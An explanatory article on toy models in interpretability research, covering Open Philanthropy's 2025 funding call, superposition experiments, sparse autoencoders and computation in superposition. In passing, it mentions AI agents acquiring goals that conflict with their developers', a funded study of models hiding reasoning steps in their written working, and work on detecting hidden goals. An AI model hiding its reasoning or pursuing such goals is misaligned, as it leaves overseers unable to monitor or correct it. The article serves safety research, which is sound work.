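# Toy models in interpretability research and in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals

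## What is a toy model, and what did Open Philanthropy want to fund?

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy model is a small or idealized network that researchers build to isolate one aspect of how larger networks work. The larger networks are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Toy models belong to a field called mechanistic interpretability, which aims to "comprehensively specify the computations underlying deep neural networks", according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). They became prominent in 2022, when the AI company Anthropic published "Toy Models of Superposition", a study of how a small network can store more features than it has dimensions (both terms are defined below). In February 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed toy models among 21 areas of AI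 safety research it wanted to fund.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the numbers it receives. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Each position in the list is a dimension, so a layer of width 4,000 produces a list of 4,000 numbers. The model's weights determine how strongly each number in one list affects each number in the next. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and a large model has billions of unlabeled weights.

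A neuron is a unit in a layer that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. One common rule, the ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to understand a network by finding out what each neuron responds to.

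Researchers therefore usually look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and that the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are (4, −3), it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, although neither activation is zero. A researcher couldn't tell from either dimension alone whether the text was French.

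Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its weights to the algorithm it runs. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1). Its output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's. Someone with only these weights could work out that the first neuron counts the inputs that are 1, that the second is active only when both are, and that the subtraction cancels the count in that case. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible combinations of inputs, so anyone can check the explanation completely.

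Nobody can do the same for a large language model. Its possible inputs are too many to list, and there is no independent record of the features or algorithms inside it, so an interpretation can look convincing and still be wrong. Researchers often know which features or algorithm a toy model contains, because they made the data or wrote the weights themselves. They can also train the same small network hundreds of times, changing one property of the data each time, and some toy models are simple enough to prove theorems about. But a result may hold only for the toy model. A small network trained on artificial data may lack whatever makes a large one behave as it does, and researchers can't find this out by studying the small network alone.

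### The call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's call was a request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public invitation to apply for grants on stated subjects. The main document, *Request for Proposals* (2025), gives an expected budget of roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Single grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organization. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The deadline was April 15, 2025, but Open Philanthropy kept accepting late applications, which it held to a higher standard, and later told applicants that it would consider full proposals into September.

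A separate guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), defines a toy model as "a deliberately simplified neural network that mirrors specific aspects of large language models". According to the guide, such a network is typically very small, trained on carefully constructed synthetic data, or idealized enough to analyze mathematically. The definition therefore covers networks that are never trained, such as one whose weights a theorist writes down to prove that a network of a certain size can do a certain task. It also ties toy models to language models, whereas the main document describes them more loosely as proxies for "some important dynamic within deep learning".

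Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the programme as a whole. AI agents near human level might acquire goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and existing safety techniques might fail for systems far beyond that level. For those more advanced systems, it wanted "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems". Toy models suit the search for a theory better than the near-term problem, because a project on a tiny network rarely produces a safeguard that a company could install.

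The 21 areas fall into five groups, and "Toy models for interpretability" is one of seven areas in the group on model transparency. Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 as favorites and marked three with a dagger to show that it set a high bar for them. Toy models are among the ten with neither mark. Open Philanthropy advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally to choose a starred one. The only starred area in the transparency group was "Applications of white-box techniques", which means using a model's internals to achieve a practical goal. A researcher equally able to study a toy model or steer a real one therefore had a reason to propose steering.

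Open Philanthropy also cautioned that the list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of importance. Toy models are a fair example of this. Jake Mendel co-wrote the announcement, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists him as a program officer. He has done theoretical work on toy models, some of which the guide cites.

### Two kinds of project

Some of the projects Open Philanthropy suggested use a toy model to explain a puzzle found in language models, such as feature splitting. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of candidate directions and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. When researchers make the list longer, a single feature often splits into narrower ones. For example, a "mathematics" feature might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Open Philanthropy wanted to know which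 properties of the data cause this. In a toy model, the experimenter controls those properties and could, for instance, give the data a nested structure and vary how often the subcategories occur. The same suggested project covers features that are not separate straight directions, such as the days of the week, which language models can arrange around a circle.

In-context learning is another of the suggested subjects. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers dispute whether the model is learning anything or only recognizing which of the tasks in its training data the examples resemble. To study this with a toy model, one could train a small network on sequences of number pairs (x, y), where each sequence follows either y = x or y = 2x, and then give it examples that follow y = 3x. The network would continue with 3x if it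 fits a line to the examples, but would probably answer 2x if it only chooses between familiar tasks.

A more theoretical suggestion was to generate training data from hidden variables with known causal links, and to see whether those links are easier to find in a network's weights and activations than in the data. If so, interpretability could be a way to learn about the world as well as about networks.

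The one eligibility criterion for all such projects was that the proposal had to name the phenomenon it would investigate and give clear reasons why understanding it was important. This ruled out toy models that were interesting only in themselves.

The guide's other request was for researchers to reverse-engineer a wider range of small networks completely, whether or not a particular puzzle about language models prompted the work. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out the algorithm that lets a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, do addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Open Philanthropy credited them with a concrete example of what success in interpretability looks like. Other researchers then studied related networks and tested their methods on the original. Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to worry about "overfitting to this toy model and its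 close relatives", which here means refining tools to suit the network everyone tests them on, only to find that they fail on others. Clock arithmetic is far more regular than language, so a tool that exploits the regularity could easily look better than it is.

Open Philanthropy's suggested new targets included networks that update beliefs as a sequence unfolds. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads three times in four. After one head, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin is biased from 0.5 to (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. Earlier work had shown that small networks trained on sequences from hidden processes hold such probabilities in their activations, where a linear formula can read them out. The project would explain how the networks carry out the update, which the earlier work had not done.

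Other possible targets were networks that implement finite automata or Boolean circuits. A finite automaton is a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads symbols; two states are enough to track whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s. A Boolean circuit combines true-or-false values, as the two-neuron network above does. The ambitious version of the project would find general rules for how networks represent such machines and show where the description stops fitting what the network does.

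Open Philanthropy also hoped to use newly understood networks to test whether a better understanding of a network's mechanism allows shorter formal proofs about its behavior. For a network with finitely many inputs, running every input proves how often its output is correct, but that proof is usually very long. Someone who knows why the network works should be able to skip most of the cases. If so, the length of the proof would measure the quality of an explanation, which interpretability researchers otherwise tend to judge informally.

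Proposals to reverse-engineer a network had to choose one that was tractable and whose internals were likely to reveal something new about how neural networks work. The networks that are easiest to reverse-engineer often reveal the least, so applicants had to find one in between.

In the guide, relevance to language models was only a preference. Work on a puzzling phenomenon should aim "to eventually make contact with LLMs", and a reverse-engineered network should be related to them in some way. Open Philanthropy was a little firmer in the main document, where it told applicants that any project should either study language models or yield insights that plausibly transfer to them. Still, a toy-model project could end with the toy model, which was a looser requirement than in the neighboring area of more transparent architectures. Applicants there had to plan on eventually building a language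 model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model with 70 million weights, because the funder thought it hard to know without a direct test whether a new design helps in real language models.

### What became of the money

It is hard to tell how much the call helped research on toy models. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a breakdown of the grants by research area, and the public grants that most clearly match the call are for other subjects. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, attributes a $218,000 grant to a request for proposals on technical AI safety in *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs*. The grant supports a study of whether models hide reasoning steps in their written working, which was a different, starred area in the call.

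The nearest fit is one of two grants that Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won under the call. According to the university's data analytics institute (TDAI, 2025), the project will investigate the limits of transformers, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Small networks and synthetic data would suit that subject well, but TDAI does not say which of the 21 areas the grant came under or whether toy models are part of the plan.

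Three grants for related work predate the call, so they did not result from it. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* lists a $737,000 award in September 2024 for a group under Atticus Geiger. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants in January 2025, totaling $1,557,000, to Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how training data and architecture affect what a model does in new situations.

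The funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These totals are too broad to show whether funding for toy models rose or fell.

### The dispute over priorities

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to spend much time on toy models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where success has a measurable use on current models. The change came from a team led by Neel Nanda, whose clock-arithmetic network Open Philanthropy had presented as the prime example of success.

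*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) calls the newer approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers take a concrete safety problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, and apply lightweight tools to it. These tools include probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the model's activations, and steering, which changes the model's behavior by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. The researchers judge the tools by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the one they care about. A proxy task is a simplification, as a toy model is, but it simplifies the problem rather than the model. Pragmatic researchers are betting that less will go wrong if they work with the real model.

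Interpretability's record on practical tasks partly supports this position. Open Philanthropy noted in the call that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability methods outperform methods that ignore a model's internals. The guide cites an attempt to reduce bias in which steering with features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better than careful prompting. If methods applied directly to language models rarely outperform a well-written prompt, a finding about a network with a few dozen neurons is even further from practical use.

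Defenders of basic work answer that toy models led to sparse autoencoders. The 2022 Anthropic paper offered an explanation of why neurons are polysemantic, which suggested that a method for separating overlapping directions might recover the features. Researchers then built such methods and ran them on language models. A demand for measurable use in 2022 might have stopped this work at the start. At least one other funder has valued the paper similarly. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes the paper as foundational when explaining a $110,000 grant to Martin Wattenberg, a key contributor to the paper, and Fernanda Viégas.

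This is a good example, but only one, and its value depends on how useful sparse autoencoders prove to be. Open Philanthropy called them a significant breakthrough but also listed serious faults, including errors that seem to persist and a failure to find the most basic features. The history shows that a toy model can change what researchers do with large models, but it is much less clear whether this has made any large model safer.

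The two sides also disagree about timing. In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy conceded that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, but it gave two reasons to fund it anyway. First, dangerous capabilities might arrive slowly, or society might choose to slow them down. Second, if they arrived quickly, AI assistants could take over much of the research and build on work done now. The second argument suits toy models fairly well, because small networks take little compute to train and assistants could quickly catch wrong interpretations by checking them against a known ground truth. But it doesn't establish whether the results would carry over to a language model.

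## How can a small network store more features than it has dimensions?

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. To store more than m features, a network has to let some of their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of any feature that overlaps it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this superposition and built a small network to find out when it is worth the errors. Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

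### The model

The team made up the features for its network to store. Each input x is a list of d feature strengths. A strength is nonzero with probability p, in which case it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. Column i, written wᵢ, is the direction for feature i, so h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Written out, the reading is

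x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), where the sum runs over every other feature j.

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the sum of the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, each weighted by an importance that the experimenter chooses.

The first experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A linear version of the network, with no ReLU, stored only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, starting with pairs of less important features in opposite directions.

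The linear result follows from older mathematics. A linear network of this kind performs principal component analysis, which finds the m directions that preserve the most variation in the data. When the features are independent and equally frequent, these directions correspond to the m most important features. Storing another feature would reduce the error on that feature, but interference would add at least as much error.

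### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows what the ReLU changes. Suppose the features are equally important, each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the biases are zero. Because there is only one dimension, each feature's direction is a single number.

The network could drop the second feature by using the weights 1 and 0. It would make an error of 1 whenever that feature was on, so the average loss would be p.

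The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first is on, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. The same happens if only the second is on. If both are on, they cancel and both readings are 0, which gives an error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². At p = 0.1 that is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for dropping a feature. The two average errors are equal at p = 0.5.

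Without the ReLU, the reading would stay at −1, and the network would make an error every time either feature was on. The average loss would be 2p, twice the loss from dropping one feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that every linear readout of two features that share a dimension in this way leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, but that with a ReLU readout the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

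Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a third arrangement that the original team had missed. He solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and published the result as a comment alongside the 2022 paper. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about 0.71 for both, so that the features point the same way and the network can't tell them apart. In the on-off example, each reading is then the average of the two features. It is correct when both are on and wrong by a half when only one is, for an average loss of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, half the loss of either alternative. Storing the features in opposite directions is therefore the best of the three only when p is below one third.

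### Dropped, shared or separate

Larger networks, too, can drop a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. To map when each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often the features were active. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst, and averaged the results from the rest.

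The boundaries on the map were mostly sharp. Each arrangement's loss (the weighted error that training reduces) changes smoothly with p and importance, but where two of these losses cross, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. The team called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

The finding that superposition occurs has held up better than the findings about exactly when it occurs, which the comments published with the paper qualify. McGrath found that in some transitions the best weights shift gradually from one arrangement toward the next, which explains a blurry region where the three outcomes meet. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reproduced the maps and found that they look quite different with another nonlinear rule in place of the ReLU.

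### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the directions settle into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum now includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. If two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, the sum is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each has half a dimension. Three features in a triangle are 120 degrees apart, their dot products are −1/2, and each has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon the sum comes to 2.5, which gives 2/5.

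The measured values clustered at these fractions, and also at 3/4 for tetrahedrons and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. A network with 30 dimensions combined many small shapes, each at right angles to the rest, so a feature interfered only with the others in its shape.

Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by the number of features that share them. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derived this from the weights and proved that features in the toy model must fall into such separate groups once they use up all available capacity.

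In a pentagon, the bias reduces interference between neighboring features. Neighbors are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds a positive amount to its neighbors' readings, which the ReLU alone would let through. For very sparse features, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated that the best pentagon has directions of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. A feature of strength 1 then reads as 1.37 − 0.28 = 1.09, and each neighbor as 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. If the feature's strength is below about two thirds, its neighbors read as exactly zero. The bias also cancels very weak features, so the network misses them.

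Elhage and colleagues doubted that these shapes would turn up in real networks, writing that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably partly a quirk of the toy model. They expected superposition itself to generalize, along with the mix of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less sure about the geometry and how it develops in training.

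One reason for caution is that the experimenters generated new data at every step, so the network could never memorize its training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on fixed datasets of various sizes. The data had 10,000 features, each active once in a thousand inputs, and the model had two dimensions in which to store them. On small datasets the feature directions showed no clear pattern, but the training examples formed a neat polygon, because the network had stored the examples, instead of the features, in superposition. On large datasets it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. As dataset size increased between these extremes, the network's error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

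Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and saw the same three regimes, although the boundaries between them were at different dataset sizes. He also found that the network began to learn features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the data. If language models behave similarly, they may store common ideas as features and rare passages as memorized examples in the same layer.

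### What training settles on

Elhage and colleagues noticed that features jump from one dimensionality to another during training, and that the loss drops suddenly when they do. Chen and colleagues tried to explain the jumps with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behavior.

The theory measures a solution's complexity with a number called the local learning coefficient. Around the solution is a region of weight settings whose loss is almost as low. This region shrinks as the allowed difference in loss shrinks, and the coefficient describes how fast. If the coefficient is low, many of the weights can change without raising the loss much, so the solution is simple in the sense that it constrains the network little.

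The team studied six features in two dimensions. A pentagon ignores the sixth feature, so that feature's two weights and its bias can vary freely within limits. A hexagon fixes all three numbers, and each adds a half to the coefficient, which rises from 7 to 8.5. In return the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048. Now suppose that someone starts with a wide range of possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to favor those that fit the data. With n training examples, the theory ranks each solution by roughly

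n × loss + coefficient × log n,

and the lowest total wins. Because n grows much faster than its logarithm, simple solutions win when data are scarce and accurate ones win when data are plentiful. The theory predicted a switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples, and when the team sampled weights by this method, the switch came between 600 and 700.

This result supports the theory, but networks don't learn by Bayes' rule. In ordinary training, which adjusts one set of weights step by step, the loss paused at the values calculated for known shapes, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. The team therefore proposed that a Bayesian switch underlies every jump in training. This remains a hypothesis, and the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest in the Bayesian experiment, never appeared in the training runs. The theory identifies places where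 training may pause, but it does not yet predict when training will move on or where it will go.

Researchers at Timaeus, a Good Ventures grantee, are still pursuing singular learning theory, but the wider problem is unsolved. In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), Levine invited mathematicians to work out which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

Networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random table of weights, then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature. In one network,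 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron.

The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, so the team started every neuron with a bias of about −1. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tried. The change makes a network easier to interpret with unusually little effort, but it works only if the network has enough neurons. The network above had twice as many neurons as features and 16 times as many neurons as inputs. A language model probably has far more features than neurons, and when the team tried simple ways to reduce the compute needed for extra neurons, performance got much worse.

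### How far the explanation reaches

Superposition can explain why many neurons are polysemantic, but such neurons can also arise without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both features affect both neurons, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) notes a 2023 finding by Victor Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can also appear incidentally, for instance as a side effect of regularization (penalties that keep weights or activations small). A researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron therefore can't conclude that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

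Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition directly by estimating a layer's effective number of features with a sparse autoencoder and dividing by its number of neurons. As the toy model would predict, compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because their inputs were not sparse.

As superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' network, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. The 2022 paper suggested that superposition might be the cause. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. But Bereska and colleagues also found that in image classifiers with plenty of capacity and an easy task, such training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust.

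The toy model's features were also mostly independent of one another, whereas words and ideas tend to occur together. In small experiments in the 2022 paper, features that were always active together ended up at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less room, and merged into one if there was even less. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues used real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. They trained the same kind of network to compress and restore these lists.

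In this setting interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if "December" slightly raises the reading for "Christmas", that usually brings the reading closer to the correct value. The network can use this by giving related words similar directions. When the team compressed the words into 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, because each month appears most often with its neighbors. For 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network restored the word better when given the whole passage than when given the word alone.

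These shapes resemble the ones researchers have found in language models much more closely than pentagons do, and they answer part of Open Philanthropy's question about features arranged in circles. But a circle can also come from a calculation. Networks that do clock arithmetic arrange numbers in a circle because they add using the sines and cosines of angles, even though no two numbers in their data are correlated. Researchers therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether it reflects the statistics of the data or a calculation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features occur together, which is easy for months but harder when nobody knows what the features are.

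### A prediction about larger models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) extends the toy model to study scaling laws, the regular way a language model's prediction error falls as the model grows. In this version, features occur with different frequencies, as words do, and a term added to training controls the amount of superposition by shrinking or lengthening the feature directions.

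When there was little superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on the feature frequencies in the data. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. This is because, if the axes are turned so that one direction lies along the first axis, the squared overlap is the square of the other direction's first coordinate, and that direction's m squared coordinates add up to 1. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it. In the experiments, this held for a wide range of frequency patterns, although the loss fell faster when a few features were much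 more common than the rest.

The team then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They modeled the loss as a constant, to account for the unpredictability of language, plus a term proportional to 1/m raised to a power. The predicted power was 1, and the fitted power was 0.91 ± 0.04.

That is close, but it does not show that superposition causes the scaling law. In these families, wider models also have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. The toy model has no counterpart to the layers that process the text, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the error from those layers falls at a similar rate. They also treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature, which provides little evidence about the more abstract features that interpretability researchers hope to find. The prediction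 is also not unique to superposition. Loss fell as 1/m in an earlier toy model too, because wider networks average out the noise of many units doing the same job. A more direct test would be to train language models that differ only in width, or only in how much their features overlap.

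## Can the stored features be recovered, and can a network compute with them?

In a language model, researchers can see the activations but don't know the feature directions. They train a sparse autoencoder to find the directions from the activations alone. This method assumes that only a few features are active at once, so each set of activations should be a sum of a few directions from a long list.

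### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder takes the activations h and first computes a strength for each entry i in its list:

aᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

h′ = v₀ + Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction that entry i stands for. Training adjusts all the directions and constants to reduce

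|h − h′|² + λ Σ aᵢ|vᵢ|,

averaged over many sets of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. The factor |vᵢ| closes a loophole, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder's reading of each feature slightly too low, even when its directions are perfect. Suppose that only one entry is active, with value a, that its direction is correct and has length 1, and that the feature's true strength is s. The loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2.

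Templeton and colleagues' longest list had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active for a given token, and reconstructing the activations from them accounted for at least 65% of the variation. But the team had no definitive test of whether the list was right.

Synthetic data let researchers check an autoencoder's output against known features. The experimenter picks the true directions, activates a few at random, adds them up, and gives the autoencoder only the sums. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, did this soon after Anthropic's 2022 paper. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they reported that a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty could find the known features, which they had not expected from such a simple method. To score it, they found the learned direction most similar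 to each true direction and averaged the similarities, as they described in their 2023 slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. A score of 1 means that the learned list includes every true direction, but it may also include any number of false ones.

*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the synthetic result but noted that the original method had struggled on real language models. One possible reason was that the synthetic data were too easy.

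### Good reconstruction without recovery

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tried a much harder case, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Their autoencoders explained about 67% of the variation but matched only three of the directions. Templeton and colleagues had reported roughly the same level of explained variation for Claude.

Suppose, for example, that the activations have two dimensions and the true features point along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). An autoencoder could instead learn the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), none of which matches a true feature. With the strengths ReLU(h₁), ReLU(−h₁), ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(−h₂), it would still rebuild every possible point exactly, using at most two entries at once.

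The sparsity penalty should discourage this. For a single true feature of strength 1, the penalty is 1 if the list has the right direction and about 1.41 if the autoencoder combines two wrong ones. But when features are related, the penalty can be lower for the wrong list. Suppose that "dog" and "animal" have directions at right angles, and that "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. If each has its own entry, the penalty for a dog with both features at strength 1 is 2. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder toward an "animal" entry that is inactive for dogs, and a researcher reading the list would find a feature with puzzling exceptions.

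Language is full of such relations, which independent synthetic features lack. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark of 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, so researchers can test autoencoders on this problem while still knowing the right answer.

Comparisons with random networks also cast doubt on the usual measures of autoencoder quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that these measures are broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random starting weights. Shi and colleagues cite a related result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

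Autoencoders can still learn something about the model. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared autoencoders for ten layers of a trained model with autoencoders for the same layers of a random copy. On the random copy, the learned directions interfered with one another almost as little as possible for that number of directions. On the trained model they interfered more, so they did reflect something the model had learned. But a list of directions can reflect the model's training without containing the features the model uses.

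Synthetic data can't show whether a network can compute with the stored features, because the experimenter only adds up straight directions and no network uses them. Such data also leave out features that lie on curves, such as the months of the year, which form a circle. Networks trained on board games come closer to a full test, since the rules supply known features and the network has to use them.

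### Sharing neurons

Elhage and colleagues had already asked in 2022 whether a network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which were usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. Two neurons are enough for one input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, the network learned this solution, using two neurons for each input.

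The team then had a network with 40 neurons compute the absolute values of 100 inputs of declining importance. Forty neurons are enough to handle 20 inputs separately. Each neuron handled one input when the inputs were rarely zero. When the inputs were zero often enough, the neurons handled several inputs each, and the network approximated the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons.

Some neurons treated their inputs very unequally. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 for A and −½ for B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. If B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. A second neuron subtracts heavily from B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. Elhage and colleagues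 could not say how much extra computation such tricks provided, because making the inputs sparser also changes the task, which makes the losses incomparable.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, chose a task that is easier to analyze. There are d features, each 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at a time. For every pair, the network has to work out whether both are 1. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x + y − 1), but neurons can also share the work:

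1. Let each neuron read a random selection of the features, including each one with probability q. It adds up the features it reads, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of its features are on.
2. To find out whether A and B are both on, take the average of all the neurons that happen to read both.
3. If A and B are on and nothing else is, each of those neurons has the value 1, so the average is 1. If only A is on, each has the value 0.
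4. If A and C are on but B is off, the neurons that also read C wrongly have the value 1. Only a fraction q of them do, so the average is about q instead of 0.

With 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05, about 25 neurons read any given pair, and each unrelated feature that is on adds about 0.05 to their average. A cutoff of one half separates yes from no as long as few features are on. If A and 20 unrelated features were on, the average would be about 1 even with B off.

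If each feature arrives on its own input, the number of neurons this method needs grows only as a power of log d, while the number of pairs grows as d². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, interference between them raises the required width to roughly √d. In a deep network the errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues added layers between steps to reduce them. Their deep networks need a width of roughly d^(2/3).

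They also proved that a linear formula can read out every pair from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though that layer was never trained to compute anything. So being able to read a concept from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The same applies to the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

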